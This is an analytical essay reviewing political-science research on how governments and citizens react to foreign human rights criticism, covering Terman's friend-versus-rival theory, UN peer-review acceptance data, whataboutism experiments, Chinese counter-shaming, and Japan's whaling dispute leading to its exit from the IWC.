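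The Chinese boycott targeted France, although Polish leaders had threatened to boycott the Games first and Angela Merkel of Germany had joined them. Chinese state media reported on Sarkozy but not on the Polish leaders or Merkel. This may not be the only reason France was targeted, because protesters had also attacked the Olympic torch relay in Paris. The boycott shows that reactions to foreign criticism can go beyond survey answers, and they seem to depend more on which criticism people hear about than on how much foreigners criticize.

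Citizens can react against foreign criticism even when officials make concessions. In March 2015 the Chinese authorities arrested five feminist activists and held them without trial. Foreign governments and public figures, including Hillary Clinton, condemned the arrests, and others appealed in private. The activists were released on bail a month later, and by most accounts the embarrassment helped. Yet Gruffydd-Jones's experiments suggest that the kind of American statements state media reported made ordinary Chinese people less willing to support the activists.

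## How the critic's identity changes the response

Chinese citizens in Gruffydd-Jones's first experiment became less critical of the state of women's rights in their country after reading American criticism, but the same criticism from the African Union had no effect. Rochelle Terman develops a theory of such differences in *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, arguing that governments tend to take criticism from friends seriously and defy criticism from rivals, and that rivals are much quicker to criticise. The evidence for this is fairly good on what governments agree to and what citizens think, but weaker on whether governments then behave better or worse.

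### Friends and rivals

States rely on one another for security, trade and status, so criticising a partner is risky. Terman told UChicago News that leaders usually criticise a friend only when they care strongly about the principle at stake, and then try not to offend too much. Many Muslim nations, for example, have refused to condemn China's treatment of the Uyghurs because they fear damaging a profitable partnership. A rival has no such partnership to protect and gains from making the target look bad, so it will criticise whether or not it cares about the abuse, and usually in more inflammatory language. Terman calls criticism meant to brand the target as morally inferior "weaponized shaming", according to Aloisi's review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*.

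A government can learn more about a critic's motives from a friend's criticism than from a rival's if rivals tend to criticise whether or not they care about the issue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks any given friend or rival is 50 percent likely to care about torture. Friends speak up 60 percent of the time if they care and 5 percent of the time if they don't. Rivals speak up 90 percent of the time if they care and 80 percent of the time if they don't. If a friend criticises, the government should now think there is a 92 percent chance that the friend cares. If a rival criticises, the chance is only 53 percent.

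A friendly government that cares about the issue may also weaken ties if nothing changes. In the leader's choice described earlier, a friend's criticism mostly increases the harm abroad from refusing, while a rival's mostly increases the penalty for seeming to give in. Terman concludes that shaming is most common where it is least likely to help.

Terman's dissertation lists three conditions that make defiance more likely: weak ties between critic and target, a critic who lacks credibility because of bias or inaccuracy, and criticism that denigrates the target instead of its conduct. Criticism from rivals often meets all three, but a rival can be polite, and friends can also be inaccurate. The theory therefore leaves rivals more room to criticize each other without provoking defiance than a short summary of it suggests.

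Terman's main example of a rival's criticism failing is the 2010 and 2011 campaign for Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom an Iranian court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. North American and European governments loudly condemned the sentence. Terman argues that this led Iranian officials to defend the stoning law as essential to their religious authenticity and political independence. This defiance was verbal, and doesn't by itself show that Iran stoned more people.

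Terman's example of criticism between friends is the American response to the murder of Jamal Khashoggi. She thinks Saudi Arabia would have gone further than releasing some dissidents if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognising Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's immunity. This is plausible, but nobody can check it.

### Which recommendations states accept

Terman tested the theory on the Universal Periodic Review, together with the political scientist Erik Voeten. Because the outcome reports record which recommendations each state accepted, researchers can see how the same government answers different critics. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They graded each by how much it asked of the state:

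| What the recommendation asks for | Share accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing much, such as sharing good practice | 96% |
| General action, such as "engaging with" a problem | 84% |
| A change of conduct | 56% |

They measured friendship by how similarly two states vote in the UN General Assembly, whether they have a formal alliance, whether one sells arms to the other, and whether one gives the other aid.

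States made milder recommendations to their friends. For each standard deviation (a typical difference between pairs of states) closer in UN voting, the average recommendation was 0.13 points milder on the three-point scale. Formal allies were only 0.04 points milder. A donor that sends a tenth of its aid to one country would be about 0.06 points milder toward it. The figure for a donor that sends all its aid to one country is 0.64.

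The 2008 review of Tunisia, then under an authoritarian government, is an example of this mildness. More than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate Tunisia. Japan, a donor, called the country a model of democracy, and France, a donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression.

But friends took part in each other's reviews more often than other states did, and military allies made 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding kind. So allies criticise each other harshly more often than a short summary of the theory would suggest.

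When friends did criticise, they had more success. A state was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation for each standard deviation closer the critic's UN voting was to its own. For the most demanding recommendations, the increase was 8 points. These estimates control for the recommendation's subject, how demanding it was, and lasting differences between countries, such as some governments' tendency to accept nearly everything.

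Being close to the government helps a critic, but what the critic asked for mattered more. Acceptance falls from 84 percent for general advice to 56 percent for calls to change conduct. Among demanding recommendations, those about women, children and trafficking were 16 points more likely to be accepted than the comparison group, and those about migration were 12 to 14 points less likely. A critic would have to be two standard deviations closer to gain as much as it would by raising women's rights. Terman's figures therefore suggest that the critic usually matters less than the criticism, though she says it matters as much, and perhaps more. The gap between a close ally and a bitter enemy can, however, be several standard deviations.

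In *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, Cox (2019) finds that recommendations reflect both alliances and how well states actually respect human rights. Terman and Voeten found that states were more willing to accept recommendations from critics with better records than their own.

### What acceptance shows about conduct

A state that accepts a recommendation is making a promise that it has to report on at its next review and that local campaigners can quote in the meantime. UPR Info, the non-profit that compiled the data, calculated that about two and a half years later, states had fully or partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 percent of those they had not.

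The gap doesn't show that accepting a recommendation made governments act. A government that already plans to pass a law against trafficking will readily accept a recommendation to pass one. Terman and Voeten treat acceptance as a meaningful sign of compliance, but say their findings cannot show how the review affects human rights in the countries reviewed.

Governments may also accept more recommendations from friends because friends ask for things the government is already willing to do. States under review encourage friendly governments to speak, and one diplomat described the review as a way for states to protect each other from criticism. A friend can find out beforehand which reforms the government is already working on and recommend those. Terman and Voeten adjust for how demanding each recommendation was, but they use only three grades, so "end torture in police stations" and "ratify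 a protocol on prison visits" could easily receive the same one.

The study is weakest as evidence of backlash. A government that rejects a rival's recommendation has refused to promise something, but its conduct may not change. If rivals' recommendations regularly made conduct worse, we might expect some deterioration after reviews, but Schmidt found none. Helpful criticism from friendly governments could have offset the harm, but routine recommendations from rivals, delivered in a few minutes in Geneva, are probably too mild and obscure to provoke much backlash. A president's televised denunciation could have a very different effect.

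### Domestic, diaspora and foreign critics

Terman also ran survey experiments on Americans, which Keen describes in his review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*. Respondents largely supported international criticism of human rights abuses unless their own country was the target. Criticism of the United States backfired in several ways, and made people less willing to campaign for human rights. This suggests that backlash among citizens is not limited to authoritarian countries or state-controlled media. Tingley and Tomz, however, found that foreign criticism turned Americans against a government that had only partly kept a climate promise.

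In an experiment for *Whose critique matters?*, Abramson, Menon and Gitlin had Jewish Israelis read criticism of Israel's human rights record from an Israeli, a Jewish American or an American. They also varied whether the critic was speaking to an Israeli or an international audience, and compared the answers with those of people who had read no criticism.

Israelis agreed more with the Israeli critic and thought better of him or her. Criticism from either kind of American made them less supportive of improving human rights practices, while criticism from the Israeli did not. They thought the Jewish American had better intentions than the other American, but that did not prevent the backlash. The Israeli's criticism seemed less constructive when delivered abroad, while location made no difference for the Americans. This fits Hornsey's unwritten rule that insiders shouldn't complain in front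 of outsiders, but the audience did not affect any other outcome.

In *Whose critique matters?*, Abramson and colleagues suggest that human rights organisations work through local networks or involve activists from the diaspora. Their results support using local networks, at least for avoiding harm, but involving the diaspora is harder to defend because respondents reacted against diaspora critics too. They also acknowledge that the direct impact on public opinion was limited, so a domestic critic may avoid offending people without persuading many of them.

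Two details of this experiment fit poorly with Terman's theory. She holds that people react defensively because they suspect the critic's motives, but Israelis thought the Jewish American critic had better motives and still moved away from what that critic wanted. Perhaps the difference in perceived motives was too small to matter. The United States is also Israel's most important ally, so on a simple reading of the theory, American criticism should have been relatively welcome.

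The most likely explanation is that her theory is mainly about governments. An Israeli minister has to think about American weapons and UN votes, but an Israeli reading a private American's opinion does not. Tingley and Tomz's results also suggest this, since American citizens reacted similarly to criticism from allies and from other countries. If citizens react to all foreign critics in much the same way, an ally's advantage must come largely from its effect on officials.

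### Why critics carry on

If criticism of rivals so often fails, governments need another reason to continue it. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, looked for that reason among voters in the criticizing country. In March 2022 she told 1,200 Americans about an imaginary foreign country that violated human rights. Half of them read that the US government had publicly condemned the country at the UN. Everyone read that the violations continued, so success could not explain any approval of the condemnation.

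| Average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 | Without condemnation | With condemnation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of how the US government handled the situation | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Belief that the US government respects human rights | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Belief that the US is moral | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Belief that the US is powerful | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Opposition to torture in the US | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Condemnation that achieved nothing raised approval by 2.3 points, which is a very large effect for a survey experiment. It also made Americans think their own government respected human rights more, although the government had done nothing at home. Opposition to torture fell slightly (p = 0.03). Bassan-Nygate attributes this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something good, or whose group has, feel freer to do something bad. The torture result should not carry much weight, because in her second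 experiment the effect appeared only after statistical adjustments and came from criticism of non-allies.

That second experiment, with 3,000 people in June 2022, also told respondents whether the offending country had security and economic ties with the United States. Condemnation raised approval by about 1.4 points overall. The gain was 0.2 points larger when the target was an ally, but this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

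American voters seem at least as happy to see their government criticise an ally as a country with no close ties to the US. So when governments go easy on their allies, they must have a reason other than public opinion, most obviously the risk to the alliance. This supports the part of Terman's theory that explains who criticises whom.

The experiments probably exaggerate the reward. Respondents compared condemnation with no condemnation, not with raising the matter privately or cutting off aid. They also rated how the government had handled one episode, and few people vote on a single episode. Bassan-Nygate checked the pattern against surveys from more than 70 countries between 2008 and 2020. People whose governments criticised more countries in the Universal Periodic Review were somewhat more likely to vote for the party in power. The association was weak, and she acknowledges that it may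 not be causal. Popular governments may simply be more active abroad.

Failed criticism can still benefit the critic. Terman, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma, argues that when a target responds defiantly, the critic can present the defiance as further proof of bad character. A government that mainly wants to discredit a rival then has a reason to criticise again. Keen compares this with the Cold War, when the West and the Soviet bloc denounced each other for decades. He suspects that neither side much intended to reform anyone.

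### What reviewers made of the theory

David Forsythe, reviewing *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, considers the central claim sound but not new, since diplomats have long known that influence depends on the relationship between critic and target. His example is the war in Gaza in late 2023, when Iran criticised Israel loudly and the United States quietly told it to be careful about Palestinian civilians. Israel, he argues, no doubt discounted Iran's criticism and gave Washington's at least some attention. He praises the book's evidence and thinks it is partly new in questioning whether foreign criticism strengthens domestic campaigners. Terman also estimates how much the relationship matters, and finds a moderate effect.

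Cronin-Furman (2025), in *Beyond the Backlash*, thinks the book's attention to critics' mixed motives and multiple audiences applies beyond relations between states. That seems right about the motives, since a campaign group also has donors and supporters to please. But a campaign group has no alliance to withdraw, so a government can ignore its criticism without the risk it would run by ignoring an ally's.

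Keen agrees with much of Terman's book but worries about how governments might use it. Terman recommends engaging with an abusive adversary rather than isolating it, and Keen replies that engagement easily turns into complicity. He researched Sri Lanka's 2009 assault on the Tamil Tigers, during which the government won support at home by calling its Western critics hypocrites, much as Terman would expect. Yet Western governments also passed up major opportunities to press it over its "safe zones" for civilians, which were plainly unsafe. Keen wants more frank talk, with more attention to how the other side receives and exploits it. He also points out that criticism often comes with sanctions, which can themselves strengthen a bad government by making people depend on its patronage and by enriching smugglers.

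Terman (2025), in *Response to David Keen's Review of The Geopolitics of Pressure*, responds to other parts of his review but not to his point about complicity. That point is the most serious practical objection, because a government that wants to protect a profitable friendship can cite the danger of backlash as a reason to keep quiet. Her theory does offer a partial answer, which is that friendly governments should speak up more than they do and accept some damage to the relationship.

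### Do allies persuade because they are trusted, or because they can withhold something?

Keen advises critics to appeal to values they share with people in the target country. Terman agrees that this can work, but she thinks it does so by signalling that the critic is sincere and wants to cooperate, not by making the target feel guilty by its own standards. The target then complies to protect a relationship it benefits from, whether or not it thinks the demand is right. Terman points to people who move between cultures and change their behaviour to fit in, even when the local rules mean nothing to them. Hypocrisy does damage for a similar reason, since it makes people suspect that the critic's real aim is to degrade them.

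Trust and leverage both matter in her account. Trust stops the target from dismissing the criticism as an attack, and the relationship gives the target something to lose. The two usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate. But a critic can have only one of them, as when a small, well-liked country with nothing to withhold criticises a larger one, or when a distrusted rival buys a third of the target's exports.

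The peer-review data don't clearly support either explanation. States were more likely to accept recommendations from countries that sold them arms, which looks like leverage. But they were not reliably more likely to accept recommendations from countries that gave them aid, and for the most demanding recommendations the relationship with aid was not statistically significant. Similar voting at the UN had the most consistent effect, though it is a less obvious form of leverage than aid. It may reflect trust, a shared outlook or many mutual favours. A state can also accept a friend's recommendation out of courtesy, which is much easier than acting on it by, for example, freeing prisoners.

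There is somewhat better evidence that a critic's leverage affects a government's conduct. Chinese authorities released more unsentenced prisoners around high-profile meetings with the United States, a country they had little reason to trust, presumably because they wanted the meetings to go well. Murdie and Davis found that criticism by human rights groups did more good when other outsiders added their own pressure.

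Criticism from a friend with leverage can still fail. Bassan-Nygate cites a 2024 article by Jordan Becker, Sarah Kreps, Paul Poast and Terman as evidence that shaming can lead governments to do less of what the critic wants. The article is about American presidents who shamed NATO allies over their share of the defence burden, and few critics can withhold more from their friends than the United States can from those allies. A European government that raised its defence budget straight after a public scolding might look as if it were taking orders, and voters can resent that even from an ally.

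## How governments answer criticism: denial, counter-accusation and sovereignty

A government criticized from abroad usually has to reply, both to the critic and to its own citizens. Some replies do it little harm and leave it free to change course quietly, while others commit it to the conduct that foreigners objected to, so that stopping later would be humiliating.

A critic who accuses a government is claiming that it did something, that doing it breaks a rule, and that the critic is entitled to complain. Officials can dispute any of these claims, change the subject to the critic's own record, or accept the accusation and boast about what they did.

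- Deny the facts. In 2002 John Bolton, a senior official at the US State Department, accused Cuba of running a biological weapons programme. The Cuban government denied it, and Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, notes that many Americans, including former president Jimmy Carter, had doubts too.
- Reinterpret the rule. After 2001, American leaders and lawyers tried to redefine torture and justify it legally, an episode that Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me By Your Name*, contrasts with abuses that nobody tries to defend.
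- Attack the critic's record. In December 2004 the American mission in Havana put up Christmas lights around a neon "75", the number of dissidents Cuba had detained the year before. The Cuban authorities answered with billboards outside the mission showing American soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.
- Reject the critic's standing. In 1999 the US Congress passed a resolution to commemorate the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The *People's Daily* accused the Americans of using human rights "to interfere in others' internal affairs and trample upon their sovereignty", as Gruffydd-Jones records.
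- Wear the label with pride. The Organization of American States expelled Cuba in 1962 and agreed to readmit it in 2009. Fidel Castro refused to rejoin what he called "a disgraceful institution", which made exclusion a mark of honour.

The billboards were counter-shaming, because they publicised the critic's abuses. They were also whataboutism, because they did not explain why 75 Cubans were in prison.

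### Disputing a label or taking pride in it

Adler-Nissen studies how governments respond to stigma, which critics impose by attaching a discrediting label to a whole country, treating it as different from "normal" states and reducing its status. She expects a government to accept the label if it shares the values behind it and respects the critics' authority, as West Germany eventually did over the Nazi past. Otherwise it may insist that the label doesn't fit or turn it into a source of pride.

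In early 2000 the far-right Freedom Party of Jörg Haider, who had praised Hitler's employment policies, joined Austria's government. The other fourteen members of the European Union froze bilateral relations with Austria, and media across Europe described the whole country as xenophobic. Austrian leaders rejected the label and said that their country shared Europe's democratic values, while their supporters blamed "domestic traitors" for the sanctions. Chancellor Wolfgang Schüssel also threatened to veto the admission of new members to the Union.

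Denmark and other small member states increasingly sympathised with Austria. In September 2000 three experts appointed by the fourteen governments reported that the sanctions had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the Freedom Party. The governments lifted the sanctions, and Schüssel called it "a great triumph".

Adler-Nissen suggests that the label may have entrenched the far right, because two far-right parties held a third of the seats in Austria's parliament after the 2008 election. This is weak evidence, because that election came eight years after the sanctions, and in 2002 the Freedom Party's share of the vote had fallen from 27 percent to 10 percent. She also claims that the sanctions ended broad support for the European Union among Austrians. That would be a more direct backlash, although it concerns Austrians' opinion of their critics, not the conduct being criticized.

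Cuba's leaders proudly presented their country as a socialist alternative to the United States, and left-wing Latin American governments admired them for it. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo for the eighteenth year running, by 187 votes to 3. Adler-Nissen concludes that the United States had made itself the offender. But a government could vote against the embargo and still deplore Cuba's treatment of dissidents.

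Pride of this kind also requires resources. Soviet subsidies and trade kept Cuba's economy going until the end of the Cold War, and Venezuela later supplied oil in exchange for doctors and teachers. Adler-Nissen thinks a state needs allies or economic strength to turn a stigma against the critic. A poor country recovering from a civil war may have to accept foreign rules to get help rebuilding.

### Which criticism reaches the public

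A government that controls the press can keep criticism from its citizens instead of answering it. In Gruffydd-Jones's collected cases of foreign pressure on China, American criticism was more than twice as likely to appear in the *People's Daily* as criticism from other Western sources, and more than ten times as likely as criticism from non-Western countries.

After violence in Urumqi, in western China, in July 2009, Western leaders were fairly restrained, but Turkish ministers called the Chinese crackdown "genocide", and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation complained about disproportionate force. Chinese state media reported neither criticism and instead attacked French and American journalists for their coverage. Chinese readers would presumably have found it harder to dismiss an accusation from Turkey than one from the West as a rival's plot to hold China back.

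State media can also change how the public sees a criticism. European countries regularly led draft UN resolutions on human rights in China during the 1990s, and many non-Western countries signed them, but Chinese newspapers portrayed each one as an American attack. Chinese media rarely mention the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, but they covered the 1999 Tiananmen resolution. American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a few weeks earlier, so the media could present the resolution and the bombing as parts of the same campaign against China.

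Foreign criticism doesn't always reach the Chinese public. In 2014 the authorities told websites not to report President Obama's call, at a summit in Beijing, for China to open its internet. The government was hosting him and had good reason to avoid a quarrel. The *People's Daily* also reported less American pressure than usual in the four weeks after Chinese leaders visited the United States. When Xi Jinping visited Britain in 2015, protests over human rights made the front pages there, but Chinese media did not mention them.

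Editors may report criticism that readers would hear about anyway, so that readers keep trusting the paper. This probably explains some of the coverage, since criticism that had appeared in the *New York Times* was almost twice as likely to appear in the *People's Daily*. It doesn't explain why state media ignored an accusation of genocide from Turkish ministers but publicised the award of the 2016 Martin Ennals Prize for human rights defenders to Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur academic serving a life sentence in China. Gruffydd-Jones notes that the prize received little attention in the West, but China's state news agency denounced it as "blasphemy".

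He acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders intended. His collection also comes from English-language sources, which probably miss some non-Western criticism. The pattern still fits a government that wants its citizens to hear about foreign criticism when they are likely to see it as an attack on China.

### China's reports on the United States

The Chinese government has made counter-shaming routine. For more than twenty years the information office of its cabinet, the State Council, has published reports on human rights in the United States, usually soon after the State Department publishes its annual reports on other countries. The Chinese reports give officials a list of American abuses to cite when they answer American criticism. The *People's Daily* often places stories about the Chinese reports next to stories about American reports on China.

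Chinese state media often answer American criticism with counter-accusations. Gruffydd-Jones studied the *People's Daily*'s coverage of racial discrimination in the United States from 1979 to 2023. The newspaper published almost twice as many stories on the subject in the four weeks after American criticism of human rights in China as at other times. The comparison accounts for how much the *New York Times* was writing about race, so the increase wasn't just a response to events in America.

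Coverage also rose after geopolitical incidents between the two countries, but that result was only borderline significant, and a different measure of tension was unrelated to coverage. So the newspaper seems to have used coverage of American racism mainly to answer criticism. Issues that discussed racism were more likely to call the United States a "hegemon", but no more likely to call it an "enemy". Gruffydd-Jones infers that the aim was to undermine America's claim to judge others, not to stir up anger against it.

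### Whether whataboutism persuades the critic's citizens

A government that publicises its critic's abuses may be trying to persuade the critic's own voters. Chow and Levin (2024) tested whether this works. In 2021 they gave 2,452 Americans two invented stories, set in 2027, in which the United States criticised a foreign government and threatened to punish it. In one, the foreign government had secretly given 60 million dollars to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it had kept refugees in violent, overcrowded detention centres. The foreign government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random.

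Some respondents then read that the foreign government had made no comment, and others read that it had denied wrongdoing. The rest read that it had accused the United States of double standards and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its claims about American conduct. The accusation was about similar conduct in recent years, similar conduct long ago, or the torture of terrorism suspects, which was unrelated to either story.

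| Accusation against the United States | Fall in approval of US behaviour, compared with no comment | Fall in support for sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar and recent conduct | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar conduct long ago | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated conduct | 7 points | No significant change |

Whataboutism worked best when the two cases were closely comparable. It also worked better than denial, which suggests that a government with a weak case on the facts may do better by pointing to its critic's record. Chow and Levin were surprised to find that it hardly mattered whether the counter-accusation came from a friend or a rival of the United States. Approval of American behaviour fell by 22 points when the accuser was Germany and by 21 when it was Russia.

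Statistical analysis of the answers suggests that about a third of the fall in approval occurred because respondents came to doubt that the criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. A much smaller part came from seeing the two countries as morally equivalent. Respondents could apparently lose interest in punishing the accused government without thinking well of it.

Chow and Levin tested American responses in a second experiment with 3,200 people in January 2022. In its stories, American officials dismissed the comparison as a distraction, admitted fault and described improvements, or pointed to their country's better motives or wider record. None of these responses helped in the election story. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record on refugees reduced the damage to approval by 8 points, and admitting fault and describing improvements reduced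 it by 11.

The fact-checkers' confirmation makes these effects larger than they would often be in real life. A government that answers criticism with a false or exaggerated comparison can't count on independent experts to back it up, and newspapers in the critic's country may not report the comparison at all. The respondents were citizens of the criticizing country, not the target. Whataboutism weakened their support for punishing the foreign government, but the experiment can't show whether a government that escaped punishment would behave worse.

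Accusing critics of racism is a more personal kind of counter-shaming. Búzás and Bassan-Nygate (2024), in *Race, shaming, and international human rights*, studied it in two American experiments with 6,739 respondents, using criticism of Israel and China. The criticism lowered support for both countries, and accusing the critics of racism restored only part of it.

The criticism did not make respondents more antisemitic or more hostile to Asians, so it would have been wrong to accuse it of spreading racism among them. Critics could still look racist, but respondents saw the criticism as less racist when it included a statement condemning racism. Adding such a statement is an easy precaution against this kind of reply, both for campaigners and for governments officially at odds with the target.

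### When counter-shaming draws attention to abuses at home

A newspaper that condemns racism in America has to tell its readers that racism is wrong. Chinese authorities heavily censor discussion of ethnic minorities, so readers there rarely see the subject discussed so openly. Gruffydd-Jones therefore suspected that propaganda about American racism might make Chinese readers think about minorities in their own country.

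He tested this in 2018 with 409 Chinese internet users and again in 2019 with 974. Some read a paragraph about discrimination against African Americans and Muslims in the United States, and others read neutral information about minorities around the world. The propaganda benefits were clear in the second experiment:

- The share with a negative view of the United States rose from 59 to 69 percent.
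- The share reporting the highest level of patriotism rose from 66 to 75 percent.

But people who had read about American discrimination also rated discrimination in China almost 7 points more serious on a 100-point scale. Their support for policies such as a ban on ethnic and religious discrimination rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. The smaller first experiment gave similar results, although its increase in perceived discrimination was borderline significant.

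Some respondents may have realised that disapproving of discrimination was the acceptable answer. Gruffydd-Jones can't rule this out, but notes that reading about discrimination in Iran had weaker effects, although respondents condemned Iran just as strongly. The difference in effects between the American and Iranian versions was not statistically significant, so this is only mildly reassuring. The samples were also more urban and educated than China's population and included very few members of minorities.

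Interviews gave similar results. In 2016 his team told 70 people in an eastern Chinese city about discrimination against women in the United States and asked what they thought. Fifteen said it made the Americans look hypocritical, the reaction a propagandist would want. But 26, including 20 women, brought up the position of women in China without prompting.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in April 2022, during Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown, when the authorities promoted a hashtag calling America the country with the world's biggest human rights deficit. It received more than 580 million views in one night on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. Users added the phrase "Call me by your name" and filled the hashtag with complaints about China's own lockdowns and human rights record. Most of them were presumably already angry about the lockdowns, and the hashtag mainly gave them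 a place to say so.

After the Abu Ghraib photographs appeared in 2004, Arab governments encouraged outrage at American torture while using very similar methods themselves. Activists in Jordan, Yemen and elsewhere took the opportunity to demand an end to torture at home. When new reports of American torture appeared in 2014, Arab leaders were much less willing to publicise them.

Chinese editors may see the risk too. In the four weeks after the *People's Daily* mentions American racism, it is 50 percent more likely than usual to write about minority rights in China, almost always favourably. Gruffydd-Jones thinks the propaganda authorities are trying to reassure readers who have become more curious because of the earlier coverage. That is plausible, though editors may also just want to contrast American failures with Chinese successes.

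This side effect differs from the backlash in his earlier experiments, where American criticism of China made Chinese people less concerned about women's rights. A story about American racism mentions no Chinese failing, so readers have no reason to defend their country as they did in those experiments.

### Punishing the critic

Some governments also retaliate against their critics. In August 2018 Canada's foreign ministry publicly called on Saudi Arabia to release detained activists, including the women's rights campaigner Samar Badawi. Saudi Arabia called this interference in its internal affairs. It expelled the Canadian ambassador, froze new trade and investment, and ordered thousands of Saudi students to leave Canada. The two countries did not restore full diplomatic relations until 2023.

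Retaliation on this scale gives everyone who sees it more reason to avoid criticizing Saudi Arabia, including other governments with Saudi contracts. Saudi Arabia limited its own losses by continuing to sell oil to Canada. The measures punished Canadians and Saudi students, but they don't by themselves show that the authorities treated the detained activists any worse.

### When a reply commits the government

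Replying to criticism mostly makes it easier for a government to carry on as before. Successful whataboutism reduces the foreign penalties for refusing to change, but that alone gives a leader no new reason to behave worse. In the earlier example of the dozen activists, the leader would still leave them alone even if whataboutism removed every foreign penalty, because the protests would hurt him more than the hardliners' approval would help him. Whataboutism would lead him to jail them only if he already wanted to and had held back for fear of the foreign reaction.

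A denial can help critics later, because a government that denies torturing people has accepted that torture is wrong. Katzenstein's *Reverse-Rhetorical Entrapment* describes how governments under criticism express support for human rights or sign treaties because this seems to have few consequences, and campaigners then use those commitments to press them to do more. But a government that has denied running secret prisons also has a stronger reason to keep them hidden, so a denial may encourage tactical substitution.

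A government that denies a critic's right to judge it commits itself to not obeying that critic, which makes seeming to give in more damaging. It can do so without doing more of what was criticised. A year after telling Washington to mind its own business, ministers can still adopt the reform it wanted and present it as their own idea, especially if a domestic group or a friendly country has also asked for it.

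When a government reinterprets a rule to permit its conduct, that conduct can become harder to reverse, because officials begin to rely on the new interpretation. Once government lawyers have approved a harsh method of interrogation, interrogators can use it openly within the service, and a later leader who forbids it has to admit that the lawyers were wrong. Gruffydd-Jones cites research finding that American torture worsened human rights in countries that had joined American counterterrorism programmes, although other governments responded by publicly restating their opposition to torture.

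Defending the conduct with pride is the most dangerous reply, because it ties the nation's honour to that conduct. When Iranian officials defended stoning as essential to the country's religious authenticity, they made it harder for later governments to abolish the practice without seeming to give up that authenticity. In the example of the activists, a similar show of independence made jailing them worthwhile for the government.

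None of the experiments on replies followed what governments did afterwards, so this ordering rests on reasoning and a few cases. Speeches are a poor guide to a government's commitment, because officials can easily drop an argument. Passing a law or leaving an international organisation is a better sign, because the government would have to reverse it in public, and its opponents could call the reversal a surrender.

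## Japan's whaling dispute and its exit from the International Whaling Commission

A government can also respond to criticism by leaving the institution where it is criticised. Japan did this in 2019, when it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling after three decades of foreign condemnation. The Commission is a body of member governments that has regulated whaling since 1948, both to conserve whales and to keep the whaling industry orderly. Michal Kolmaš, a specialist in Japanese foreign policy, argues in *When Shaming Fails*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the criticism had virtually no effect on Japan's government or society. Japan defied its critics, but it now kills about half as many whales as it did just before it left, and none in the Antarctic.

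### From the moratorium to research whaling

In 1982 the Commission set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season and the 1986 coastal season, and agreed to review this moratorium by 1990. Such a decision does not bind a member that lodges a formal objection. Japan objected, arguing that the ban had no scientific basis, and its whalers kept hunting.

Japanese boats fished in the American exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing. Under a 1979 law, the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, Japan risked losing its share of that fishing if it continued commercial whaling. Kolmaš thinks Japan weighed whaling against access to the fishing grounds and chose the fishing. Japan withdrew its objection to the whaling moratorium in 1986 after talks with the United States, according to the Fisheries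 Agency of Japan's briefing on whaling, *捕鯨をめぐる情勢* (2025).

The effect on the hunt was large. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* lists 2,769 whales killed by Japan in the 1986 coastal season and the following Antarctic season, and 241 two years later.

Japan said it killed those 241 whales for research. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for science, and Miyaoka (2002), in *Counterproductive Pressure on Japan's Scientific Whaling*, dates Japan's decision to use this clause to 13 March 1987. The next day, its whalers caught their last minke whale in the Antarctic for commercial purposes. That year the Commission passed a resolution calling for the research to be postponed, but Japan went ahead. Critics have called the research a front for commercial whaling ever since.

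The research catch grew to 540 whales in 1995 and 1,238 in 2005, when Japan roughly doubled its Antarctic target to about 850 minke whales a year. Japan's conduct looks most like a backlash in this period, because it expanded the hunt while foreigners were condemning it. But Japan may well have wanted more whales regardless of the criticism, and even the 2005 catch was less than half the commercial catch of 1986.

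### The judgment of 2014

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over the Antarctic hunt. According to doc.surf's *Whaling in Japan*, the court found in 2014 that the programme broke the whaling convention and was not for scientific purposes, and ordered Japan to stop. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014/15 season. It then drew up a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, which it met every season from 2015/16 to 2018/19.

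The new programme's target was about 60 percent below the old one of 850 whales, but Japan had been catching far fewer than 850. It took 103 in the Antarctic in 2012/13 and 251 in 2013/14, so once whaling resumed after the judgment, the actual catch was higher than just before it. The campaign group Sea Shepherd had been sending ships to obstruct the whalers, which probably explains part of the earlier shortfall. The judgment led to one season without killing and a smaller official plan, but the hunt continued.

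### The exit and the years since

Japan wanted the Commission to grant quotas again, which requires three-quarters of the votes. Japan's Fisheries Agency counts 21 Japanese requests for a coastal quota from 1990 onwards. Members voted down some of them and Japan withdrew the rest. In 2014 Japan asked for a quota of 17 minke whales, and the members voted it down. In September 2018 it proposed a new committee on sustainable whaling to recommend catch limits. The members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions, and Japan's delegates warned that the country would have to reconsider its membership.

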